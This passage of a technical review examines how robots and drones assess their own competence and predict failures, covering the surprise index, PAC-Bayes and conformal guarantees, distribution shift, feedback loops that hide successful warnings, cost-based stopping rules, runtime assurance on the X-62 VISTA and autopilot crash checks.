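In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (2025), Conlon, Acharya and colleagues applied outcome assessment to a simulated 2.6-kilogram aircraft. The aircraft had one minute to fly within 25 metres of as many of six targets as possible. A neural network trained on 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random control movements predicted how the aircraft would move. Each second, a planner used this network to try out possible series of control movements, chose the best one and carried out its first step.

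For the assessment, the researchers simulated the mission 25 times in calm air and 25 times in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Result | Calm | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Charge left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to reach the first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The time to the first target averaged almost the same in both conditions but varied twice as much in the wind. Sometimes the wind carried the aircraft to a target sooner, and sometimes the aircraft reached its first target only in the last few seconds.

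For results that come in whole numbers, the researchers add 1 to each excess in *U*, so that a run that just meets the standard counts in its favour. An invented set of results with the same average and spread as the windy flights shows how this works. Suppose 10% of flights visit four targets, 50% three, 25% two, 10% one and 5% none. If the standard is three targets,

*U* = 0.10 × 2 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.70

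*L* = 0.25 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.60

and the score is 0.1 / 1.3, or about 0.08. If the standard is four, it drops to about −0.88. The actual study gave similar results. In the wind, the aircraft had "fair" confidence of visiting at least three targets and "very bad" confidence of visiting four. In calm air, the score was 1 for three targets and −1 for four.

The confidence labels can overstate certainty. According to Conlon and colleagues, a score above 0.5 means "very good" confidence and a high certainty of success. The aircraft in calm conditions received this label for the goal of finishing with at least 40% of its charge. But if the final charges followed a bell curve with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 23 points, about 30% of flights would have finished with less than 40%. The score would still be about 0.6, because the flights that met the goal would exceed it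 by a wide margin. On the scale used in the 2022 ground-robot study, the same score would be only "good", since the top label started at 0.75.

A perfect score from 25 runs also does not rule out occasional misses. If the aircraft actually missed its third target on 11% of flights in calm air, a set of 25 runs would still contain no misses about one time in twenty. The researchers did not check the forecasts against separate flights, real or simulated. The study shows that the score falls when wind makes the mission harder, but not how often an aircraft with a given score succeeds.

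### When the model leaves out the cause

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a simulated ground robot that had to reach a goal within 60 seconds of driving. Its path crossed ground that halved its speed, and a wall blocked the path farther on. The robot's model contained neither. Ten simulated runs before the start gave a high score because the way was clear in every run. Once the robot was close enough to detect the wall and add it to the model, the score fell almost to zero. Running more simulations at the start would not have changed the first forecast.

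Checking every assumption in a model is impractical, because there are too many and nobody can list them all in advance. Instead, a program can compare the model's predictions with what happens and repeat the assessment when they disagree. The researchers measure disagreement with the surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the observed outcome *e*:

surprise index = Σ *p*(*i*) over all *i* with *p*(*i*) < *p*(*e*)

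The name is confusing because a low index means a big surprise. Suppose the model predicts that after 20 seconds the robot will be 10 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 9.5 metres, the index is 0.62 and nothing happens. If it is at 8 metres, the index is 0.046, which with a threshold of 0.05 triggers new simulations from the robot's actual position.

The researchers tested the index on simulated and real robots, with 20 runs in each condition. For the real robot, they used sandbags as rough ground and a cardboard box as the obstacle.

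| Condition | Average index, simulated robot | Average index, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model includes the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Model leaves out the rough ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Model leaves out the obstacle | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The same rough ground gave a high index when the model included it and a lower one when the model left it out. The index therefore responds to errors in the model, not simply to difficult conditions.

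Calculating the index took about 0.003 seconds, while a full assessment took about 46 seconds, so it makes sense to run the assessment only when the index is low. A higher threshold triggers more assessments and keeps the score closer to one that the program recalculates at every step. But the score recalculated at every step was also a forecast from the same kind of simulation, so the comparison doesn't show how well either score predicts real failures.

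Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) provide better evidence in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*. Their simulated robot chose among three delivery points in an area with craters and dust, and made 100 attempts under each condition. When the obstacles moved after the start, a robot that reassessed its chances and could switch destinations made significantly more deliveries than one that relied on its first forecast. When the obstacles didn't move, the difference was not significant.

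A low index shows that the model is wrong but not what it is missing. In ten demonstrations with a real robot, the researchers put a box in its path. The score fell to "very bad", and a person drove the robot around the box. The score then rose to "very good", and the robot finished on its own. The program could add the box to its simulation only because the camera recognized a printed tag on it. Without the tag, the new simulations would have started from the right place, but the simulated robot would have driven straight through the box, and the program would again have made a wrong forecast with high confidence.

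Simulation time is a further obstacle for a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep moving to stay up, whereas the ground robot could stand still during an assessment. Simulating the one-minute aircraft mission 25 times took about 47 seconds on a laptop. At 15 metres per second, an aircraft would fly about 700 metres before the new forecast was ready.

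## How far a failure forecast can be trusted

Most of the error rates in the previous sections describe a particular set of tests, but an operator needs to know the error rate for future flights. Statisticians can sometimes calculate a guaranteed upper limit for that rate, as long as the future flights resemble the recorded ones.

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, calculated such a limit for a drone and tested it on real flights. The drone, a small Parrot Swing, had to fly past a set of obstacles. A neural network steered it by choosing from a list of fixed movements based on a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance. A second network, the failure predictor, received 20 depth images a second and used the latest four to predict whether the flight would end in a collision. After an alarm, the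 drone stopped and landed. Stopping took about half a second, so the alarm had to come at least ten images before impact.

### A limit on the error rate

The researchers counted an error if the drone crashed without a warning, or if the predictor raised even one alarm during a flight that would have been safe. Each flight therefore gives one result, right or wrong. This simplifies the statistics because results from separately generated obstacle courses are independent, whereas consecutive images from one flight are closely related.

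The limit comes from PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The theory deals with a range of slightly different networks instead of a single one, and the error rate is an average over that range. Engineers fix a starting range, called the prior, before they use the main training data, and training then shifts it. If there are *N* training courses, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

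true error rate ≤ error rate in training + √((*KL* + ln(2√*N*/δ)) / 2*N*)

*KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the networks from the prior. Networks that had to change a lot to fit the training courses may have memorised them, so they get a larger penalty. The other term, δ, is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong because the training courses were too unrepresentative.

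With δ = 1% and no change from the prior, the penalty is about 2.2 percentage points for 10,000 courses and about 19.5 points for 100.

Farid and colleagues trained the prior on 10,000 simulated courses and used another 10,000 to train the final predictor and calculate the limit. They did this for two settings. In the standard setting, the obstacles were in random places and the drone flew fairly straight. Without the predictor, it crashed on 25.3% of simulated courses. In the harder setting, some obstacles were hidden behind others and the drone flew in curves. It crashed on 51.4% of those courses.

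| Share of flights with a wrong prediction | Standard | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed limit | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Real flights | 6.7% (1 of 15) | 13.3% (2 of 15) |

The simulated rates are less than three percentage points below the limits, so the limits are both safe and fairly tight. The real flights add much less evidence than they appear to in the table. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from 0.2% to 32% with one error in 15 flights, and from about 2% to 40% with two. A predictor that was wrong a quarter of the time, twice the guaranteed limit in the standard setting, would still have about an 8% chance of making no more than one error in 15 flights.

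All three errors were false alarms, so no drone crashed without a warning. But the standard setting had only two crashes, and a predictor that misses half of all crashes would catch both a quarter of the time. The nine crashes in the harder setting are better evidence.

Even the real flights used depth images that a computer generated from motion-capture measurements of the drone's and obstacles' positions, so they did not test the predictor against glare, blur or a faulty depth camera. In a second experiment, where a robot arm with a real camera picked up mugs, one version of the predictor was wrong in 4 of 30 trials, or 13.3%, slightly above its limit of 13.0%. The researchers suggest that the small number of trials or differences between simulated and real images may explain this. The drone's guarantee strictly covers only courses generated in the same way as its training courses, which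 were simulated.

### The fewest errors and no alarms

A predictor can meet a limit on its total error rate and still be useless for preventing crashes. Only about a quarter of the flights end in a crash, so a predictor could miss half of all crashes and stay within the standard limit of 12.8%.

Farid and colleagues give an extreme example. An imaginary robot observes a number *o* and is also affected by a disturbance it cannot observe. Each is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The robot fails if the two add up to 1 or more, which happens 12.5% of the time. If *o* is positive, the chance of failure is *o*/2, so even the highest possible *o* means only a 50% chance of failure. Predicting success every time therefore makes the fewest errors, even though it misses every failure, and more data would not lower its 12.5% error rate.

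Their remedy is to measure the two kinds of error separately and then weight them:

weighted error = (1 − λ) × share of failures missed + λ × share of successes flagged

Each share is calculated within its own group, so failures count just as much when they are rare. The weight λ sets how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed failure, and depends on the consequences of each.

With equal weights, the best predictor for the imaginary robot raises an alarm whenever *o* is above 0.25. It misses about 6% of failures and flags 29% of successes. Its total error rate is 27%, more than twice that of the predictor that never raises an alarm, but anyone trying to prevent crashes would prefer it. Farid and colleagues also derived a PAC-Bayes limit for the weighted error. When they varied λ for the drone, the error rates in simulation stayed close to the guaranteed ones.

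### When crashes are rare

In the 15 standard flights, the predictor raised three alarms and two were correct. This proportion would be very different on a drone that seldom crashes. As an illustration, suppose that a drone crashes once in 1,000 flights and that the predictor misses no crashes. Suppose also that it flags 1 in 13 safe flights, as it did in the real test. Then

P(crash | alarm) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 1/13) ≈ 1/78

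In 1,000 flights, the predictor would raise one correct alarm and about 77 false ones. There are so many false alarms because there are now far more safe flights, not because the predictor is worse than before.

Nobody has measured this figure of 1 in 78, and it depends on a single false alarm. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of 1 in 13 runs from 0.2% to 36%, so the share of correct alarms could be from about one in three to one in 360. The test flights were also short, and a ten-minute flight would give the predictor 12,000 images, any of which could set off a false alarm.

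For half of the alarms to be correct, the predictor could flag only about 0.1% of safe flights. To show with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate was this low, a team would need about 3,000 safe flights with no false alarms.

Rare crashes weaken the guarantee as well. The limit on the weighted error includes a penalty of

(5/3) √((1 − *p*) ln(2/δ) / *Np*)

where *p* is a cautious estimate of how common the rarer outcome is. With 10,000 courses and δ = 1%, this penalty is about 0.07 if a quarter of flights crash. If one in 1,000 crashes, it is about 1.2, and since no error rate can exceed 1, the limit is then worthless. Bringing the penalty back down to 0.07 would take over three million courses. Farid and colleagues name this as a limitation of their approach, and of statistical approaches in general. The systems they tested succeeded at most 87.5% of the time, and they expect a system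 that succeeds 99.9% of the time to be much harder to cover.

### A guarantee from a few dangerous examples

Another method, conformal prediction, can limit missed failures with far less data. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied it to a system that warns drivers about other cars. The system already predicted how close the nearest car would come. They used conformal prediction to decide how small that predicted distance had to be before the system gave a warning.

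Suppose engineers collect 19 situations that became dangerous and note the predicted distance in each. They set the threshold at the largest of these distances, which belongs to the situation that looked safest. The system then warns the driver whenever the predicted distance is at or below the threshold. It misses a twentieth dangerous situation only if that one looks safer than all 19 others. If the new situation is of the same kind as the recorded ones, each of the 20 is equally likely to look safest, so the chance of a miss is 1 in 20, or 5%.

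With 99 examples, the engineers could ignore the four that looked safest and set the threshold at the fifth. The chance of a miss would still be 5 in 100, but the lower threshold would cause fewer false alarms.

This argument holds however the program predicts distances, even if it predicts them badly. But if its predictions are poor, some dangerous situations will look very safe, and the threshold will be so high that the system warns all the time. Such a system still meets the guarantee, so Luo and colleagues measured false alarms separately and found rates below 1% in many of their tests.

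The method requires the recorded and new situations to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. This condition is weaker than independence. Moments from one drive are related, but each can still be exchangeable with a set of moments recorded on other drives.

Engineers can also apply the method to successful runs, as Römer and colleagues did to set FIPER's thresholds. It then limits false alarms but not missed failures. If any one of several detectors can stop the robot, their false alarms add up. FIPER's results showed this, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) mentions the same risk for its own pair of detectors. Two detectors that each flag at most 5% of successful runs could together flag up to 10%.

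### Which average the guarantee covers

The 5% in the driving example is an average over which dangerous situation comes next and which 19 examples the engineers happened to collect. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) distinguishes this *marginal* guarantee from one that holds for a particular set of examples.

A single predictor's missed-failure rate can be far from the average. Suppose 1,000 teams each collect 19 independent examples and set a threshold. Their missed-failure rates will average 5%, but about 380 teams will have a true rate above 5%, including about 135 with a rate above 10%. No team can tell from its own 19 examples whether its rate is above 5%. Farid and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied conformal prediction to their imaginary robot. The average met the 5% target, but many individual predictors did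 not.

A PAC-Bayes limit avoids this problem because it holds for all but a small share δ of possible training sets. In conformal prediction, engineers can reduce the share of bad predictors by choosing a stricter threshold or collecting more examples, though Farid and colleagues argue that this is hard and treat the difference between the methods as basic. For example, if a team sets its threshold at the safest-looking of 90 independent dangerous examples, it can be 99% sure that its own missed-failure rate is at most 5%. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of 99% guarantee for a four-legged robot, with about 400 environments.

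| | Basic conformal prediction | Stricter conformal prediction | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the limit holds | On average over all possible sets of examples | For 99% of possible sets | For a share 1 − δ of possible sets |
| Data needed | 19 dangerous examples for a 5% limit on missed failures | 90 dangerous examples for the same limit | 10,000 courses for a 12.8% limit on all errors |
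| Can the same data train the predictor? | No | No | Yes |

The last row partly explains why the methods need such different amounts of data. The conformal methods in the table only set a threshold for an existing score, so engineers need other data to train whatever produces it. A PAC-Bayes limit remains valid for whatever predictor the training produces, which requires more data.

All three guarantees are averages over situations. A drone could miss 1% of dangerous situations in daylight and 41% at dusk, and if one in ten occurs at dusk, the overall rate is exactly 5%. A guarantee for every individual image would be better, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the inputs vary continuously, as camera images effectively do, no method can provide one for every possible kind of data without making its predictions uninformative. Engineers can instead divide the situations into a few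 groups in advance and set a separate threshold for each. The drone would then need at least 19 dangerous examples from dusk alone.

Whether an average is good enough also depends on who relies on it. Luo and colleagues point out that most drivers will never be in more than one collision, so a driver has little reason to care whether the system's misses are related. A company with thousands of cars has reason to care, because one cause could make many of its warning systems fail on the same day. Luo and colleagues found little sign of such clustering in two sets of driving data, but the conformal guarantee does not rule it out.

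### New conditions

Both methods assume that future situations come from the same source as the recorded ones. If a team collects its data in summer and the drone flies in snow, the argument about 20 equally likely positions fails however much summer data the team has, because a snowy situation may look safer than all 19 summer ones for reasons other than chance.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which is about optimization software, includes a general formula for how much a guarantee can weaken. If the original limit on errors is α, the limit in the new conditions is

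α + ρ

where ρ is the total variation distance between the old and new conditions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. Suppose that the original limit on missed failures was 5%, and that 30% of dangerous situations now occur in fog, which never appeared in the data. Then ρ is at least 0.3 and the limit rises to at least 35%. The true rate may be much lower, since the formula allows for the worst case. But engineers can seldom measure ρ before they have data from the new conditions, and by then they could recalculate the threshold.

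Conditions can also change while the robot stays in the same place. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave among the reasons its conformal guarantee does not strictly hold in use.

A robot's own actions can also cause conditions to differ from those in the data. In work by Dixit and colleagues, a robot used a vision program that drew boxes around chairs, and the researchers enlarged the boxes to make up for the program's errors. The larger boxes change the robot's path, so it views the chairs from positions that may not appear in the data. From those positions, the program may make larger errors than the enlargement allows for.

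The researchers solved this by calculating the enlargement from the worst of many possible viewing positions in each environment, regardless of the robot's path. In 100 new simulated environments, the share in which the robot misclassified part of an obstacle as free space stayed within the chosen limit. A version that averaged over viewing positions exceeded the limit at every level they tested. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses the same problem in groups of machines, whose behavior changes when their safety margins are updated.

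Farid and colleagues' drone largely avoids this problem because its first alarm ends the flight. The forest drone made an emergency manoeuvre and flew on. Even if its predictor had come with a guarantee based on flights without manoeuvres, that guarantee would not have applied after the first alarm.

### How much detectors deteriorate

A predictor can still work after it loses its guarantee, so experiments are needed to measure how much worse it gets. The best recent experiments are on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports how often one small model succeeded at simulated tasks after various changes.

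| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79% |
| Different layout of objects | 64% |
| Different lighting | 60% |
| Different background | 55% |
| Different starting position of the robot | 39% |
| Sensor noise | 37% |
| Different camera view | 34% |
| Reworded instruction | 6% |

Given these figures, a failure predictor would miss more failures when the camera view changes, even if its skill stayed the same. If it caught 80% of failures in all conditions, about 4 in every 100 runs would fail without a warning in the unchanged tasks, compared with about 13 with a different camera view.

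In practice, the predictor's skill drops too. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut a model's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise the last steps before a failure. The classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on failed runs with the rectangle, but only 0.69 on failed runs where the camera image was shifted instead.

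Both figures are probably too high for new tasks, because the researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same five tasks with the same starting positions. They describe the result as separating failures from successes in retrospect, not predicting failures on independent runs.

Mahato and Ren also counted warnings in ordinary runs, where nothing covered or shifted the image. The classifier with a ROC-AUC of 0.97 started a new warning 3.3 times per run on average. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the model failed in 43 of 100 ordinary runs. But an operator who got three warnings per run would soon learn to ignore them. The researchers had set the threshold on these same runs, so the warning rate was this high even in familiar conditions.

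In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a detector for change. They started with the *SAFE* detector, which also uses a model's activations, and added runs with extra objects on the table, different backgrounds and reworded instructions to the data used to train it and set its conformal thresholds. They then tested it in further changed conditions. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

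| Test | Alarm on every run | *SAFE* | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 model | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA model | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 model | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST model | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The added data helped in every test. But in the first column, both detectors scored lower on the real robot with the π0 model than a rule that raises an alarm on every run. That rule scores well here because more than half of the runs failed, but it would be useless in practice. The detectors' scores are also averages over nine thresholds, some strict enough to miss many failures, so a well-chosen threshold could do better. Even so, nobody could rely on such a detector without first testing it where it will be used.

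Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. It prepares the detector for changes that someone anticipated, and its performance may still drop in conditions unlike any of those.

### When successful warnings remove the evidence

An operator who checks the predictor's record in daily use may underestimate its accuracy, because an alarm looks false when someone acts on it and prevents the crash. Researchers have studied this problem more in hospitals than in robotics, because doctors act on predictions about patients every day. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. When doctors treat the patients it flags and keep their blood pressure up, the program appears to have overestimated the risk.

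The same could happen with drones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 flights would crash if nobody intervened. A predictor flags 100 flights, including 16 of those 20, and landing early prevents 15 of the 16 crashes.

| | True performance | What the flight records show |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes among the 100 flagged flights | 16 | 1 |
| Crashes among the 900 other flights | 4 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 16% | 1% |
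| Share of crashes that the predictor flagged | 80% | 20% |

An engineer who saw only the records might switch off a predictor that had prevented three quarters of all crashes. If landing early had worked every time, only unflagged flights would have crashed, and the predictor would appear to rank flights in the wrong order.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a real hospital model and simulated treatments to show that treating flagged patients can make a model look less accurate. The model's true ROC-AUC was 0.86. As the simulated doctors treated more of the flagged patients, and did so more effectively, the measured ROC-AUC fell as low as 0.24, although the model had not changed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* likewise finds that worse discrimination after a model comes into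 use may be a sign that it is helping.

Retraining the predictor on such records makes the problem worse. In the drone example, the new version would learn that flights of the flagged kind crash only 1% of the time. It might then stop flagging them, and the crashes would return. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows mathematically that such retraining can also make a better model look worse than the one it replaces.

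The opposite error can also sustain itself. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a low chance of survival for a certain group of patients, so doctors do not offer them a scarce treatment. More of them die, and the next version of the model predicts no chance of survival at all. Similarly, a robot that avoids a corridor because it predicts failure there collects no data that could show the prediction was wrong.

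Ansari and colleagues show how to correct the records if one knows how many bad outcomes the interventions prevented. For the share of correct alarms, the correction is

true share = observed share + (prevented crashes per flight / alarms per flight)

In the drone example this gives 0.01 + 0.015/0.1, or 16%, the correct figure. But it is hard to know that landing early prevented 15 crashes. Someone has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and an unnoticed difference between the flights that landed early and those that did not can bias the estimate.

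A more direct solution is to ignore some alarms at random and record what happens. Ansari and colleagues consider this ethically doubtful for patients. It is easier to justify for a cheap drone over an empty field, but ignoring 10 of the 100 alarms in the example would still cause one or two crashes.

Farid and colleagues checked every alarm. Whenever the predictor stopped a real flight, they flew the same course again without it to see whether the drone would crash. With the robot arm, they let it continue after an alarm. Repeating a flight works for a light drone among fixed obstacles in a laboratory, but nobody can repeat a gust of wind. Khatiri and colleagues also point out that even in simulation, a drone sent on the same mission past the same obstacles may fly safely one time and dangerously the next, especially in borderline cases. One repeat flight can therefore show that a crash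 was possible, but estimating how likely it was takes many flights.

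## What the machine does with the forecast

Suppose the failure predictor on a delivery drone puts the risk of a crash during the rest of the flight at 3%. The decision whether to stop, which is the control half of metacognition, also depends on how bad a crash would be, how much would be lost by stopping, and how safely the drone can stop.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Assume first that stopping always prevents the crash. If the drone flies on, the expected cost is *pC*, where *p* is the probability of a crash and *C* is its cost. If the drone stops, it loses the delivery, which costs *S*. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

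*p* > *S*/*C*

If a delivery is worth $20 and a crash costs $2,000, the drone should stop when the risk of a crash exceeds 1%. At a 3% risk, flying on would cost $60 on average, which is more than the delivery is worth.

This rule needs a calibrated probability. A predictor that understates every risk tenfold would give the same flight a risk of 0.3%, and the drone would fly on. Engineers could instead set the threshold at the raw score where one flight in 100 crashes, but this amounts to calibrating the score at a single point, and a more valuable delivery would need a different point.

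Stopping can also go wrong. If the drone still crashes with probability *q* after it tries to stop, stopping costs *S* + *qC* on average, and the rule becomes

*p* > *S*/*C* + *q*

A quadrotor can often stop and hover, so *q* may be close to zero. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so stopping means an unplanned landing. If one such landing in 25 ends in a crash, *q* is 4% and the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. With the same forecast risk of 3%, the quadrotor should stop and the fixed-wing aircraft should fly on.

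Most drones have more than two options. Suppose slowing down makes the delivery late, which costs $2, and prevents half of all crashes.

| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when the risk is |
|---|---|---|
| Fly on | $2,000*p* | below 0.2% |
| Slow down | $2 + $1,000*p* | between 0.2% and 1.8% |
| Land | $20 | above 1.8% |

The option of slowing down raises the threshold for landing from 1% to 1.8%, because a cheap action already removes part of the risk.

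All these rules treat the decision as final, but a drone that can still stop safely one second later may do better to wait for the next forecast.

### Matching the fallback to the fault

A *fallback* is the safer action that a machine takes when it predicts failure. Slowing down, for example, helps most against obstacles, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A drone that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but about 3 metres from 5 metres per second. But if the battery is running out, flying slowly into a headwind can use more charge per kilometre.

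Hovering gives the software or a person time to select the next action, but it uses charge and requires working motors. Landing ends the flight before the battery runs out, but the drone needs a safe place to land and a way to recognise one. If the drone's vision is failing, it may misjudge the landing site as well, making *q* high for the same reason that *p* is.

The right fallback depends on what is wrong. The forest drone's sideways manoeuvres could improve its view of the trees but would not have helped with a cracked propeller. A warning that doesn't identify the cause, such as one based on the autocorrelation of rotor speeds, is not enough to choose a fallback.

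### Handing over to a simpler controller

A neural network may fly an aircraft well in most situations but be too complicated for engineers to verify. One solution is to have a simpler program monitor it and take over when a safety limit is at risk. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and it works for human pilots too. Automatic ground collision avoidance on military jets compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and, if it predicts a collision, rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that flying into the ground is the leading cause of deaths in F-16s, partly because hard turns can disorient pilots or knock them unconscious.

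A sudden takeover disrupts whatever the pilot was doing. The system that Singletary and colleagues built, Guardrails, instead blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre. It repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now, and finds the smallest margin *h* that would remain before the aircraft reached a limit. The command it sends to the aircraft is

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = exp(−β*h*)

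The constant β sets how early the backup starts to take control. With β = 1, the backup has 5% of the control at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and all of it at a margin of 0.

Guardrails forecasts whether an escape is still possible, and takes full control only when the escape would otherwise be lost. It therefore needs an accurate model of the escape, but not the probability of a crash or of a mistake by the pilot. For the jet, the escape was a level 180-degree turn. In earlier tests on a quadrotor, the escape was a stop, and the drone stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence.

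The jet was the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The paper appeared in 2026, but the flights took place in September 2024 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll into a forbidden area, and Guardrails kept the aircraft flying alongside the area.

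Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although the aircraft sometimes exceeded its load limit by a fraction of a g because its controls respond in a more complicated way than those in the model. This shows that the mathematical guarantee applies to the model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, rather than to the real aircraft. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. A stronger response would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control.

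VISTA can fly under the control of an AI pilot, but these tests used only a human pilot. A system of this kind also needs the aircraft's correct position. It could not keep a drone from hitting a tree if the drone's vision software got the tree's location wrong.

### What common autopilots check

ArduPilot is an open-source autopilot that runs on over a million vehicles, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026). Its safety functions include virtual fences and responses to a lost radio link. It also has a "crash check", which detects a crash that has probably already happened rather than predicting one.

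ArduPilot's *Crash Check* lists the conditions for drones with rotors. The check switches off the motors only if all of the following hold for two full seconds:

- The motors are armed, and the software does not think the drone has landed.
- The drone is not in one of two acrobatic flight modes.
- The drone is not accelerating by more than 3 metres per second squared.
- The drone's tilt differs from the intended tilt by more than 30 degrees.

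A drone in free fall accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared, so it does not meet the third condition when it starts to fall. In two seconds it would drop about 20 metres. A drone lying on its side in the grass with its propellers still turning meets all the conditions, and switching off its motors protects the drone and anyone nearby.

The rule explains why the check is so slow. A rotor drone whose motors stop in the air will almost certainly crash, so *q* is close to 100% and the software should be nearly sure before it acts. A parachute makes a fall less dangerous, and ArduPilot uses similar logic to release one while the drone is still falling.

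Other autopilots have similar checks. ArduPilot's *Crash Detection* describes one for fixed-wing aircraft that responds to sudden deceleration. The suggested setting is about 2.5 g for electric planes that vibrate little. Bitcraze's *Crash Handling* explains that the small Crazyflie drone cuts its motors by default once it has tumbled.

Even these cautious checks can trigger without a crash. In the forum thread *Copter-4.0.1 released!*, a respondent explains that poor tuning triggered the check on one user's drone. The controller was commanding a tilt of about 30 degrees, and the drone was tilting much less. In *Flight Termination triggered due to attitude failure*, a user of the PX4 autopilot describes a drone that switched off in mid-air after its estimated tilt exceeded 60 degrees. Another user suspects a failed motor, but the first user thinks the estimate was wrong and the drone had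 not tilted, in which case the safety function caused the crash.

### A robot that stops and learns

A robot arm on a table can usually stop with little risk, so it can ask for help more often than a drone can. Technische Universität München's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), a November press release, describes a robot that stops when it is unsure and waits for a person. The researchers then work through the unfamiliar movement with the robot and retrain it on such cases. Ralf Römer, one of the team's leaders, says this reduces training by up to 20%.

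The release does not explain how the robot measures its uncertainty. The method appears to come from *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, a paper by the same group, which uses a measure called velocity-field disagreement. The robot's control software starts with a random movement and turns it into a useful one in ten small steps. At each step, a network calculates a "velocity", which is the direction and size of the next correction. The researchers train two copies of the network on the same data in a different random order, then compare their velocities *v*₁ and *v*₂ for the same scene:

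uncertainty = average over the steps of (*s*/(1 − *s*)) · ‖*v*₁ − *v*₂‖²

Here *s* is the progress from the random movement to the finished one. The weight *s*/(1 − *s*) is 0 at the first step, 1 halfway and 9 at the last step, so disagreement about an almost finished movement counts most. As with other ensembles, disagreement points to missing training data. If there are two good ways around an object, both copies should have learned both, so their velocities will agree.

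The researchers set the alarm threshold from 10 successful runs per task on the real robot and 20 in simulation. Balanced accuracy was 73% on the real robot and 72% across all tests, compared with 64% for the best alternative. The method raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, which, combined with the overall balanced accuracy, implies that it caught about 63% of failures. A robot that stopped at these alarms would carry on through more than a third of its failures and stop needlessly in about one successful run in five.

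Using four copies of the network instead of two raised balanced accuracy on the real robot from 73% to 78%. But with four copies, the robot took about 2.5 times as long to choose each movement as it did with no uncertainty check, compared with 1.5 times as long with two.

For retraining, the researchers calculated the average uncertainty *U* of each task, then chose tasks at random with probabilities proportional to *U* raised to a power τ. If two tasks have average uncertainties of 3 and 1, the first gets 75% of the demonstrations with τ = 1 and 90% with τ = 2. Within the chosen task, a person demonstrated the movement from the starting scene with the highest uncertainty. Always choosing the most uncertain scene overall would have put too much effort into a few odd cases.

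The team tested this on three real tasks: putting a bowl on a plate, stacking bowls, and putting a Lego brick in a drawer. After 150 demonstrations, the robot's average success was 47%, with partial credit for completing part of a task. The best alternative way of choosing demonstrations reached 39%. The alternatives needed at least 30 more demonstrations to match the new method, if they matched it at all. Thirty is 20% of 150, which may be the source of the figure in the press release.

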